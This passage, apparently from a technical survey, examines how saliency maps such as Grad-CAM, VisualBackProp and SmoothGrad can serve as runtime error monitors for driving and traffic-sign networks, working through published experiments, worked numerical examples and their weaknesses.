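where z is the logit and r, g and b are the red, green and blue values of the pixel in row i and column j. If the three weights are 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01, the pixel scores 0.05. The FGSM attack relies on a similar gradient, but it keeps the sign and discards the size.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, point out that pixel-level maps of this kind look nearly identical for different classes. Their own method, Grad-CAM, uses the feature maps of the last filter layer, where units respond to larger patterns such as parts of objects. It computes the gradient of the class's logit y with respect to every value in feature map A_k, then averages these gradients into one weight:

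α_k = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂y/∂A_k,ij.

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

L = ReLU(α_1 A_1 + α_2 A_2 + …).

Suppose the last filter layer produces only two feature maps, each two by two values, and the network labels the sign "speed limit 50". The table shows the calculation with invented numbers.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
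|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | |
| Gradient of the "50" logit, map 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gradient of the "50" logit, map 2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 | |
| Grad-CAM map for "50" | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | |

The evidence for "50" is almost all in the top left. If the average gradients for "speed limit 80" are −0.3 and 0.5, the same feature maps give 0, 0.7, 0 and 2, with the peak in the bottom right. The map therefore depends on the class, which is useful for checking a label. Its weakness is low resolution. For example, the IDSIA traffic-sign network ends in three-by-three feature maps, so Grad-CAM on that layer would divide a whole sign into nine regions.

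*VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) describes a faster method for networks that steer cars. It uses only values the network has already computed, without gradients. It first averages the feature maps of the last filter layer, which in the example gives 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 2. It then stretches this map to the size of the layer before and multiplies it, position by position, by that layer's average map. If the top-left value of 1.5 covers four positions with averages of 0, 2, 1 and 0, the products are 0, 3, 1.5 and 0. The method repeats this back to the input, so a pixel scores highly only if the network responded strongly at its location in every layer. The calculation takes less computing than the network's original pass over the image.

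For a given image, VisualBackProp produces the same map for the class "speed limit 50" as for "speed limit 80", because its calculation doesn't use the class. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) adds that the method ignores the fully connected layers, which turn the features into an output, so the highlighted region may not be what determined the result. This matters less for steering, where there is only one output. In a classifier, an error that arises in those last layers would not show up in the map.

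### From a map to a score

The simplest score is a summary statistic, such as the average, which is (1.5 + 0.1)/4 = 0.4 for the Grad-CAM map above. A map with values of 0, 0, 0.1 and 1.5 has the same average, even though the network relied on the opposite corner of the sign.

The distance to a typical map takes location into account. Suppose the average map for correctly labelled 50 km/h signs is 1.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. The Euclidean distance from this average is 0.14 for the map in the example and 2.06 for the reversed map. Ferreira and colleagues describe a saliency monitor that makes this kind of comparison, using the typical map for the predicted class.

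*Test Automation with Grad-CAM Heatmaps* (2021) also computed an average map, for a classifier of road users at an underpass in Helsingborg, but it averaged over the whole test set and intended the result for engineers to inspect. For one misclassified image, the individual map highlighted the entire curb, which suggested that the network had learned a flawed representation of bicyclists. A distance score might have caught that error, provided the maps for correctly labelled bicyclists did not show the same pattern.

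A monitor can also check where the map peaks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tests this on a classifier that had learned to rely on a marker in one corner of its training images. When the marker was present, the peak fell on it in 96% of gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. When it was absent, the peak still fell on the empty corner in 56% of gradient maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps. The book considers this an advantage of Grad-CAM, because it reveals the network's reliance on the marker even in images without it. But a runtime monitor has to judge individual labels, and a map that usually peaks in the same corner with or without the marker is little help in deciding which labels the marker affected.

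An autoencoder allows for more variety in what counts as normal. It is a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and tries to rebuild the original from them. If engineers train it only on saliency maps from normal driving, it should rebuild similar maps well and unusual ones badly, so its reconstruction error can be the score.

All these scores measure how unusual a map is, which is only indirectly related to error. Engineers can instead train a second network to predict the first network's error directly from the map. Like Scholz and colleagues' loss-based monitor, this second network needs many errors to learn from.

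### A second network that predicts steering errors

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried the second-network approach on steering. They trained PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that computes a steering angle from a camera image, on 54,000 greyscale pictures from one front camera. They then made VisualBackProp maps and trained a second network of the same design to predict PilotNet's steering error from each map. To give the second network enough errors to learn from, they made its training maps with a deliberately undertrained PilotNet. They also had to start the second network with PilotNet's filters, they suspect because maps contain less information than camera images.

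For comparison, they trained another error predictor on the camera images themselves. They counted a frame as unsafe if PilotNet's steering angle was wrong by more than five degrees and measured how many unsafe frames each predictor flagged.

| Steering angle | Flagged from saliency maps | Flagged from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 degrees | 42% | 18% |
| 30 to 60 degrees | 56% | 51% |
| 60 to 90 degrees | 68% | 68% |

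The maps made a large difference on straight roads and gentle bends but none on the sharpest turns. PilotNet's errors grew with the sharpness of the turn, so either predictor could have done fairly well in the last row just by recognising a sharp turn, which is as visible in a camera image as in a saliency map.

Mohseni and colleagues give no false alarm rate, which makes the first row hard to interpret. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 42% of all frames would also flag 42% of the unsafe ones. If the row covered 1,000 frames, 50 of them unsafe, the saliency monitor would catch 21 and the camera monitor 9. With a false alarm rate of 2%, the saliency monitor would also reject 19 safe frames, which might be acceptable. At 35%, it would reject more than 330. The camera monitor might also have caught 21 unsafe frames with a lower threshold, but these figures don't show whether it would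 then have raised more or fewer false alarms than the saliency monitor.

Some evidence suggests that the advantage is real. The saliency-based network's error predictions were closer to the true errors on average, which would be unlikely if it predicted large errors everywhere. But most frames are presumably safe, so we can learn little about the unsafe ones from an average over all frames.

A saliency map could work better than the image it comes from because it probably makes the relevant pattern easier to learn from a limited set of training pictures. In principle, a network given the image could compute everything the map contains, since the map depends only on the image and on PilotNet's fixed weights.

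Mohseni and colleagues also suggest that their method outperforms the camera-based predictor in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018), which was trained on Swiss roads. The comparison is weak because Hecker and colleagues used a different driving network and predicted whether its steering or speed would be wrong at any moment in the next two seconds. They also had an arguably better way of obtaining errors. They trained the driving network on one third of their data and the failure predictor on another third, so the predictor learned from realistic mistakes by the same network it would later monitor.

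### Unusual maps in a driving simulator

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, used scores that need no examples of failure. They monitored NVIDIA's DAVE-2 steering network as it drove laps at a constant 30 mph in the Udacity driving simulator. Their maps came from SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to copies of the image (here 20) and averages their gradient maps. This makes the map less speckled but takes far more computing. On speed-limit images in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024), a SmoothGrad map took 80 seconds and a Grad-CAM map took 0.41 seconds.

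ThirdEye turns each map into one of three scores: its average, its average change since the previous frame, or the reconstruction error of an autoencoder that compresses the map to two numbers. As printed, the formula for the change score averages signed differences, so it would miss a shift of attention from the lane's left edge to its right edge because the gains and losses would cancel. The software may use absolute differences, since the method for setting the threshold requires positive scores.

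The better version of ThirdEye scores each second of driving by its highest-scoring frame. Stocco and colleagues set the threshold from sunny laps so that about 5% of normal seconds would raise an alarm. Their baseline was SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that applies an autoencoder to the camera images and so has no access to the steering network.

The test set had 349 failures, in which the car left the road. About a third happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness, conditions that were new to the network. The rest happened in sunshine, with networks into which a testing tool had introduced faults, for example by training them on wrong labels. The table gives the share of failures that the monitor predicted, followed by its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct. Both figures are averages over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

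| Test | Average | Change | Autoencoder | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather and darkness | 90% / 39% | 100% / 30% | 89% / 27% | 87% / 23% |
| Milder weather | 78% / 44% | 96% / 34% | 98% / 34% | 98% / 23% |
| Faulty networks in sunshine | 100% / 82% | 100% / 69% | 100% / 69% | 74% / 48% |
| Mean of the three | 89% / 55% | 99% / 44% | 96% / 44% | 86% / 31% |

The change score predicted 98% of failures three seconds ahead, or about 40 metres at 30 mph. A brief spike seems to be the important sign. When Stocco and colleagues used the mean score for each second instead of the highest, the three ThirdEye scores predicted only 50% to 67% of failures.

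False alarms are a bigger problem than the paper suggests. Precision is 44%, so more than half of all alarms are wrong. Even in ordinary sunshine, alarms in 5% of seconds would mean about three a minute, which is far too many if each one hands control back to the driver. It is also unclear how Stocco and colleagues counted false alarms, because they describe taking them from normal laps in one passage and from abnormal conditions in another.

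The perfect detection of faulty networks probably overstates how well the method works. The threshold came from the sound network, and a faulty network may produce unusual maps throughout a lap, whether or not the car is about to leave the road. The monitor could therefore have been responding to the change of network. In a real car, engineers would set the threshold using the same network that the monitor checks.

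ThirdEye's lead over SelfOracle in bad weather also looks exaggerated. The paper compares the two with a score called F3, which combines precision P and detection rate R but gives much more weight to detection:

F3 = 10PR/(9P + R).

For SelfOracle in severe weather, the paper reports an F3 of 33%, but the precision of 23% and detection rate of 87% in the same table give an F3 of 68%. Averaging over separate weather conditions could produce some discrepancy, but hardly one this large, and the F3 formula roughly reproduces SelfOracle's results on the other two tests. If 68% is right, the change score's advantage over SelfOracle shrinks from 142% to about 18% in severe weather, and from 49% to about 24% overall.

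ThirdEye still had better precision than SelfOracle on all three tests, so the maps seem to contain useful information about the steering network. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compares both monitors with methods that estimate uncertainty directly, and calls ThirdEye's scores "only a proxy of the true uncertainty".

### Ignoring what the network ignores

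A saliency map can also correct another monitor's score. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) of Vanderbilt University started with an autoencoder that rebuilds camera images, much like SelfOracle. The network they monitored estimated the distance to a stopped car so that an emergency braking system could stop in time. On one normal drive, the autoencoder rebuilt a roadside speed-limit sign badly, which raised the image's anomaly score even though the sign had nothing to do with the distance to the car ahead.

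They therefore weighted the squared error at each pixel by its saliency s:

score = average over all pixels i of s_i (x_i − x̂_i)²,

where x is the image and x̂ the rebuilt version. Suppose the squared error is 0.5 at the sign and 0.1 on the road ahead. Equal weights of 0.5 give a total of 0.30. If the map gives the sign a weight of 0.1 and the road 0.9, the total is 0.14.

The detector converts each score into the share of held-back training images that scored at least as high. A share near zero marks an unusual image. To avoid reacting to a single odd value, the detector rebuilds each image several times, combines the resulting shares into a measure of evidence M that grows when many of them are small, and keeps a running total:

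S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + M_t − δ).

The constant δ pulls the total back towards zero in normal driving, and the detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Cai and Koutsoukos also built a second detector that measures how far an image's features lie from a central point for normal images. In that version, the saliency map masks the image before the detector processes it.

Both detectors were tested on 200 simulated drives, 92 of which had heavier rain than the training data. The table adds up the results for six settings of each detector, so each of the other 108 drives is counted six times.

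| Detector | False alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 4 of 648 | 18.6 frames |
| Autoencoder with saliency | 3 of 648 | 22.9 frames |
| Distance to the centre | 4 of 648 | 14.4 frames |
| Distance to the centre with saliency | 5 of 648 | 15.4 frames |

No detector missed a rainy drive at these settings. The maps made no clear difference to false alarms, but they delayed the autoencoder's alarm by 4.3 frames. At 20 frames a second and the initial speed of about 95 km/h, the car travels nearly six metres in that time. The comparison may be slightly biased against saliency maps, because Cai and Koutsoukos chose the settings for the detectors without maps and then reused them for the detectors with maps. When they tuned the detectors to avoid false alarms altogether, adding the maps again lengthened the delays and did not reduce the number of missed drives.

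They defend the delay by arguing that slightly heavier rain barely affects the distance estimate, so an early alarm would not correspond to an error. This is reasonable for a car, where only errors matter, but they grade their detectors on the amount of rain rather than the error in the distance estimate. Their results therefore cannot confirm that the later alarms were better timed.

Another test used black lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving network. The detectors raised alarms on all 105 attacked drives, including the 36 in which the car did not crash. The lines were not designed to fool the detectors. Cai and Koutsoukos do not report separate detection rates with and without saliency.

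*InFeR* (2025) derives a saliency map from an error signal, rather than the reverse, in a robot navigation system. It scores how unfamiliar the image is, then applies Grad-CAM to that score instead of to a class or a steering command. The resulting map shows which regions made the image unfamiliar. This could help an engineer or a recovery system respond to an alarm, but it doesn't improve the alarm itself.

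### From steering to classification

All the driving experiments so far involved networks that output a number, such as a steering angle or a distance. A steering network receives the whole scene and can go wrong by relying on the background. In one example from *ThirdEye*, the map highlights the two sides of the lane in normal driving, but partly shifts to the background a few seconds before the car leaves the road. A sign classifier usually receives a tight crop with little background. A network that mistakes a 5 for an 8, the kind of mistake that Stallkamp and colleagues found on speed-limit signs, probably relies on the digits whether it reads the sign correctly or not.

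Experiments on other classifiers support this concern. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), a network that identifies tree species from photographs of bark, made 88 errors on its test images. In the misclassified images, the Grad-CAM maps for the true and predicted species highlighted the same patch of bark. The wrong species had an average probability of only 0.55, so softmax confidence would probably have been the better warning. Selvaraju and colleagues similarly found that many apparently absurd mistakes on ImageNet looked reasonable once they saw the map for the predicted class. Such maps help engineers understand mistakes, but a monitor that looks for strange maps could miss these errors.

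Adversarial images may be easier to recognise. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog's breed and for "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals. So evidence for the true classes can survive an attack, but a monitor would not know in advance which classes to check. Mohseni and colleagues mention more direct tests by Fong and Vedaldi in 2017 and Zhang's team in 2018, which trained networks to use saliency maps to help tell clean images from adversarial ones. Fong and Vedaldi's network was highly accurate, but it was tested on an attack that was not designed to evade it.

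### Heatmaps of concepts

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) replaced pixels with concepts that people can name. They monitored a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as truck, ship and dog, with 96.73% accuracy. Their method uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. They learned a simple conversion from the classifier's features to CLIP's to measure how closely the features match each of 18 concepts, such as "wheels", "metallic" and "ears".

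The heatmap is an 18 by 18 grid in which a cell is 1 if the concept in its row matches the image better than the concept in its column, and 0 otherwise. For an image of a truck, the cell for "wheels over ears" should be 1. The grid records what the network detected but not where in the image, so it is not a saliency map in the usual sense.

Before deployment, Hu and colleagues built two summary grids for each class, one from correctly labelled images and one from attacked or misclassified images that received that label. A cell in a summary is 1 if at least 60% of the images have a 1 there. At runtime, the monitor compares the new image's grid with both summaries for the predicted class. Similarity is the number of cells that are 1 in both grids, divided by the number that are 1 in at least one. Suppose the new image's grid has three 1s, and the summary for correct labels has the same three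 and one more. Their similarity is 3/4. If the summary for wrong labels has two 1s and shares one of them with the image's grid, that similarity is only 1/4, so the monitor accepts the label.

The table shows the overall results. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, except the second PGD attack, which was limited by the Euclidean size of the whole change.

| Test | Flagged | False alarms |
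|---|---|---|
| PGD | 67.8% | 20.8% |
| FAB (searches for the smallest change) | 68.3% | 5.0% |
| FGSM | 74.0% | 5.7% |
| PGD, Euclidean limit | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| Mixture of the four attacks | 63.1% | 15.3% |
| Ordinary mistakes | 16.3% | 4.9% |

The low figure for the second PGD attack is less worrying than it looks because the classifier still labelled 96.3% of those images correctly, so most alarms on them would have wrongly signalled a labelling error. The other attack results are moderately good, but Hu and colleagues used examples of each attack to build the monitor's summary grids.

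For ordinary mistakes, Hu and colleagues report a detection accuracy of about 80% in their introduction but an overall figure of 16.3%. Their results for the ten classes range from 50% to 100%. An overall rate cannot be lower than the rate for every class, so they must have calculated the 16.3% differently or made a mistake. The class results are also unreliable because the test included only about 41 misclassified images, or roughly four per class. On average across the classes, the monitor caught 74% of mistakes but rejected 28% of correct labels. With about 1,200 correctly labelled images in the test, that comes to around 30 mistakes caught and more than 300 false alarms.

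Another experiment in the paper may explain why attacks were easier to catch. Hu and colleagues tried to trace each error to either the classifier's last layer, which turns features into a label, or the earlier layers. They succeeded for 145 of the 163 errors on the full test set, and 84 of those came from the last layer. The heatmap depends only on the features, so it looks fairly normal when the features are right but the last layer assigns the wrong label. Under the first PGD attack, by contrast, 93% of errors came from the earlier layers.

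A simpler monitor could raise an alarm whenever CLIP and the classifier disagree. Based on the paper's figures, it would have caught at least 89% of the classifier's mistakes, since CLIP labelled 145 of those 163 images correctly. CLIP mislabelled only about 60 of the 5,000 test images, and the classifier also got 18 of those wrong, so the false alarm rate would have been below 1%. Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too demanding to run alongside the classifier, whereas their heatmap needs only one extra layer of calculation. They also found that CLIP handles changes in brightness badly, scoring just 14.8% accuracy in their robustness test, which would be a serious problem on the road.

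## When does a saliency map mislead the monitor?

A saliency map can mislead a monitor if it hardly depends on what the network has learned, if it looks normal when the label is wrong, or if it changes while the label stays the same. Some maps also take too long to compute during driving. Better methods reduce most of these problems, but no map can reveal that a digit was misclassified if the network relies on the same pixels when it classifies the digit correctly.

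### Maps that survive random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on a network's training. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the layer that produces the logits back towards the input, and compared a new map with the original after each step. A map that depends on training should change as the network loses what it has learned. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

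Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, as did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. Both methods' maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. A monitor built on such maps would give a well-trained classifier and an untrained one nearly the same score. It could still notice an unusual image, but a monitor that takes the image itself as input could do the same with less computation.

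Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. The other, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of images from a baseline, usually black, to the real image, then multiplies by the difference from the baseline. Because of this multiplication, the outline of a bird remained visible in both cases after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights. For example, if two black pixels have value 0 and two white ones have value 1, a trained network's gradients of 0.3, −0.5, 0.4 and −0.2 give a map of 0, 0, 0.4 and −0.2. Random gradients of −0.6, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.5 give 0, 0, −0.3 and 0.5. Both maps highlight the white pixels, but with opposite signs. Adebayo and colleagues found that the similarity disappeared almost at once when they took signs into account, so a monitor that uses these maps should keep the signs.

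SmoothGrad's maps, which ThirdEye uses, changed substantially in the shuffled-label test. VisualBackProp, which Mohseni and colleagues used, was not tested. But it ignores the fully connected layers, so it would fail the first steps of the weight test, and their monitor would predict the same steering error whether the network's final layers were intact or scrambled.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticized the checks by showing that their outcome depends on the images and the task. It trained each network to label only one of two objects in an image, such as a shape and a digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained networks looked clearly different from those for a random network.

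Whether a saliency map passes a randomisation test also depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) gave random weights to the last three layers of a classifier and found that one method's maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, while their structural similarity fell to roughly 0.5. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one map had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with its randomised version, although the ranking of the image regions had partly reversed. Cosine similarity is a poor guide when all values are positive and similar in size. For example, the maps (5, 6, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 6, 5) rank their regions in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

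Choosing a method that passes these checks is still a sensible minimum. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes them as necessary but not sufficient, since a map can depend on the network's weights and still be uninformative for a particular task. A stricter test keeps only the region that a map highlights and measures how far the network's confidence falls. On 200 images of hand signs, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) found an average fall of 54% for Grad-CAM and 97% for Grad-CAM++, a variant with sharper maps. The sharper maps left out much of the evidence because they fitted tightly around the fingers, while the network used the whole hand.

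### Many possible maps for a vision transformer

Adebayo and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on networks built from filters. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and describes each one with a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers mix information between the tokens, and in the standard design an extra token collects the information that the last layer uses to compute the logits. The transformer has no ordinary feature maps, so anyone who applies Grad-CAM to it has to choose a substitute.

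Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six sources in each layer from which a Grad-CAM map can be computed, and two ways of weighting them. For a standard model with 12 layers, that gives 144 maps of the same image and class. In their examples, some maps highlighted the dog in the photograph, others its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Maps from the last layer could be nearly blank, because only the classification token determines the label at that point. Of the 175 papers they reviewed, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that applied Grad-CAM to transformers.

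This matters less for a monitor than for a person who wants an explanation. An engineer can choose the combination of source, layer and weighting that best separates errors from correct labels, and keep it fixed. With 144 candidates and few errors, however, the best combination may have come out ahead by chance, so the engineer should confirm the choice on new images. Methods designed for transformers are another option. Both *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) report maps that changed greatly when the weights were random.

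### The right digits and the wrong speed

A saliency map that accurately reflects the network can still look normal when the label is wrong. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that the Grad-CAM maps of strong sign classifiers consistently highlighted digits, shapes and the outlines of symbols. These are the relevant parts of a sign, but the classifier can still misread the digits.

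Suppose a classifier labels a "60" sign as "80", and a monitor compares the saliency map for that sign with the average map for correctly labelled "80" signs. The average map has values of 0.9 on the first digit, 0.3 on the second and 0.1 on the rim. The map for the mislabelled "60" has values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, a Euclidean distance of 0.1 from the average. The map for a real "80" with glare on its first digit has values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, a distance of 0.62, although the classifier labels the sign correctly. With any threshold between these two distances, the monitor would accept the wrong label and reject the right one.

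The best reply is to learn the link between maps and errors from data, as Mohseni and colleagues did for steering. Their second network can flag an error even when its map looks normal overall. On signs, it might learn that a slightly fainter response to the first digit often accompanies a misreading. But if a correct and an incorrect reading produce the same map, the network has to give them the same score.

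In the opposite case, the map looks strange but the label is correct, and the monitor raises a false alarm. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested five kinds of map on 11 networks by comparing the maps with regions that people had marked as relevant. If the marked region had 1,000 pixels, for example, they took the map's 1,000 highest-scoring pixels and calculated the share that fell inside the region. A random map would score about the share of the image that the region covers, which the table gives for comparison.

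| Images | Marked region, share of image | Top pixels inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 29.7% | 29–46% |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18.1% | 20–38% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 1–3% |

Almost all the networks classified the pets nearly perfectly, yet even in the best case more than half of the pixels the maps ranked highest lay outside the animal. Larger networks did not reliably do better. The transformers' Grad-CAM scores may be unfairly low, because Cedro and Chlebus took those maps from the last layer, where Wall and colleagues found some maps nearly blank. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the map highlighted areas outside the object would reject many correct labels. Tight crops of signs should reduce this problem.

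Driving networks show the same mismatch. In one simulated scene from *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024), two networks correctly braked for a pedestrian, but only one had an attention map that made sense to a person. That network had been trained with a penalty for attention outside the relevant objects. Such training might make normal maps more regular and deviations more informative, although the paper does not test this. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) describes driving scenes in which the map gave little weight to an important cue. The paper does not establish whether the network ignored the cue or the map failed to show the cue's influence, and a monitor could not distinguish these cases either.

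### Unstable and manipulated maps

A network's output can stay the same while its gradient changes completely. Suppose a logit is three times the larger of two pixel values, a and b, which a network with ReLUs can compute. If a is 0.50 and b is 0.49, the logit is 1.5 and depends entirely on a, so the gradient map is (3, 0). If the values swap, the logit is still 1.5 but the map is (0, 3). Each pixel has changed by less than three levels out of 255.

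Gradients can fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images, which is a particular problem for a monitor that treats changes in the map as a warning, as one of ThirdEye's scores does. Stocco and colleagues chose SmoothGrad for this reason. In the example, averaging over many noisy copies of the image, with a noise level of 0.1, gives about (1.58, 1.42) before the swap and (1.42, 1.58) after it, so each value changes by 0.16 instead of 3. With only 20 copies, as in ThirdEye, the random noise would typically move each value by about another 0.3, but the change would still be much smaller than without averaging.

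Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. Adebayo and colleagues cite 2017 work by two teams, led by Amirata Ghorbani and Pieter-Jan Kindermans, showing that attackers can alter saliency maps. An informed attacker might combine a wrong label with a normal-looking map, or make the map of a correct label look suspicious. Averaging and a second, unrelated signal should both make this harder. Stickers may also give an attacker less control over the map than digital changes do. But none of the driving experiments with saliency monitors included an attacker who targeted the map, so their detection rates don't cover such attacks.

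### Counting passes through the network

The computation needed for a saliency map depends largely on how many times the network has to run. A forward pass computes the output from the image, and a backward pass computes gradients. The table lists the passes each method needs beyond the forward pass that produces the label, and includes three monitors without maps for comparison.

| Method | Extra forward passes | Backward passes |
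|---|---|---|
| VisualBackProp | 0 | 0 |
| Raw attention in a transformer | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient map | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 1, through the last layers only |
| SmoothGrad with 20 copies | 20 | 20 |
| Integrated gradients with n steps | n | n |
| One altered copy of the image | 1 | 0 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 4 | 0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes | 20 | 0 |

Raw attention, like VisualBackProp, does not depend on the class. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein, 2023) nevertheless uses it for a multi-camera driving system because it is more efficient than gradient-based methods. For a sign classifier, Grad-CAM is probably the best compromise, since it depends on the class, passed the sanity checks on filter networks and needs only part of one backward pass. Stocco and colleagues rejected Grad-CAM, arguing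 that it does not work for networks that output a number, such as a steering angle. That seems too strict, because a steering angle has a gradient just as a logit does. However, Grad-CAM's final ReLU would keep only the regions that push the angle in one direction.

Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, criticise ThirdEye for running the network several times per map, which they think may make it impractical on a car's limited hardware. Their own monitor, MarMot, needs one extra forward pass. It alters the image in a way that should have a known effect on the steering, then measures how far the steering is from what was expected. For example, if the network steers 10 degrees right on the original image, it should steer 10 degrees left on the mirrored image. If it steers only 7 degrees left, the score is 3.

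They measured running times on a small rover with a camera at ten frames a second, which leaves 0.1 seconds per image. Most versions of MarMot met this limit, but one that added noise took 0.169 seconds, apparently because of inefficient code. An ensemble of ten networks slightly exceeded the limit, and Monte Carlo dropout with 16 passes took 0.175 seconds. They did not run ThirdEye, but at the dropout monitor's speed per pass, SmoothGrad's 20 forward passes would take about 0.22 seconds, not counting any backward passes. The criticism therefore looks justified for this kind of hardware.

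*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* reports that ThirdEye ran 105 times slower than ensembles on a desktop processor. An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image. If the comparison used that ensemble, ThirdEye took about 0.26 seconds per image, in which time a car at 30 mph travels 3.5 metres. If it used a larger ensemble, ThirdEye took longer, because larger ensembles were slower. ThirdEye also used 7.3 GB of memory, against 1.37 GB for an ensemble of 50 networks. A graphics processor could narrow the speed gap by processing the noisy copies in parallel.

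ThirdEye took longer than the five-network ensemble but did not give better warnings. The ensemble predicted 94% of failures with 78% precision, while ThirdEye predicted 88% with 24% precision. The comparison has a weakness, because the ensembles were not predicting their own mistakes. Their networks were newly trained for the study and tested on recorded laps that other networks had driven.

### How well does one altered image work?

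Ayerdi and colleagues compared MarMot with other monitors as the rover followed a taped track on two circuits. In some recordings, the rover ended up off the track after the researchers filtered the camera image, changed the surroundings or installed a faulty network. The table gives the percentage of recordings with an alarm on each circuit, using the best version of SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor.

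| Monitor | Normal laps | Filtered images | Changed surroundings | Faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirrored image | 0 / 10 | 35 / 65 | 44 / 56 | 100 / 100 |
| SelfOracle | 0 / 0 | 17 / 27 | 18 / 11 | 12 / 9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 7 / 3 | 31 / 37 | 11 / 11 | 53 / 33 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 50 / 33 |

Mirroring worked best on the rover, but not on the Udacity simulator recordings from the ThirdEye study. There, SelfOracle caught every failure in bad weather, while mirroring caught 54%. For faulty networks in the simulator, the best alteration, giving every pixel the same colour saturation, caught 88% of failures.

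MarMot also raised many alarms when a disturbance did no harm. On the first circuit, mirroring flagged 50% of the laps with milder filters, which the rover completed safely, but only 35% of the recordings in which stronger filters made it leave the track. This may be partly because the monitor had less time to raise an alarm in the harmful cases. A safe lap lasted about 20 seconds, while the rover left the track about 7 seconds after a harmful disturbance began.

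## Does combining the three signals catch more errors?

Combining monitors that miss different errors catches more errors than using any one alone, but it also produces more false alarms. The gain should be largest where attacks and ordinary mistakes both occur, because a perturbation detector can flag an attacked image even when the network's confidence score is high. Few experiments have measured this gain on traffic signs, so much of the evidence comes from other kinds of images.

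### The arithmetic of combined alarms

Suppose three monitors each catch 80% of errors with a 5% false alarm rate, and the car rejects a label if any of them raises an alarm. If the monitors are independent, all three miss 0.2³ = 0.8% of errors, but the combined false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. If they all miss the same errors, the combination still misses 20%, and the false alarm rate could triple because their false alarms may fall on different labels.

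The table adds two stricter rules, again for independent monitors.

| Rule for rejecting a label | Errors missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 20% | 5% |
| Any of the three | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| At least two of the three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.01% |

A rule that requires alarms from two of the three monitors misses fewer errors and raises fewer false alarms than a single monitor. But voting makes sense only if the monitors respond to the same kinds of error. If an attack triggers the perturbation detector but leaves confidence high and the saliency map normal, the combined system raises no alarm.

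Real monitors usually fall somewhere between independent and identical. For two monitors that miss shares m_1 and m_2 of the errors, the share that both miss is

m_1 m_2 + r √(m_1(1 − m_1) m_2(1 − m_2)),

where r is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 20%, both miss 4% of errors when r is 0, 12% when r is 0.5, and 20% when r is 1.

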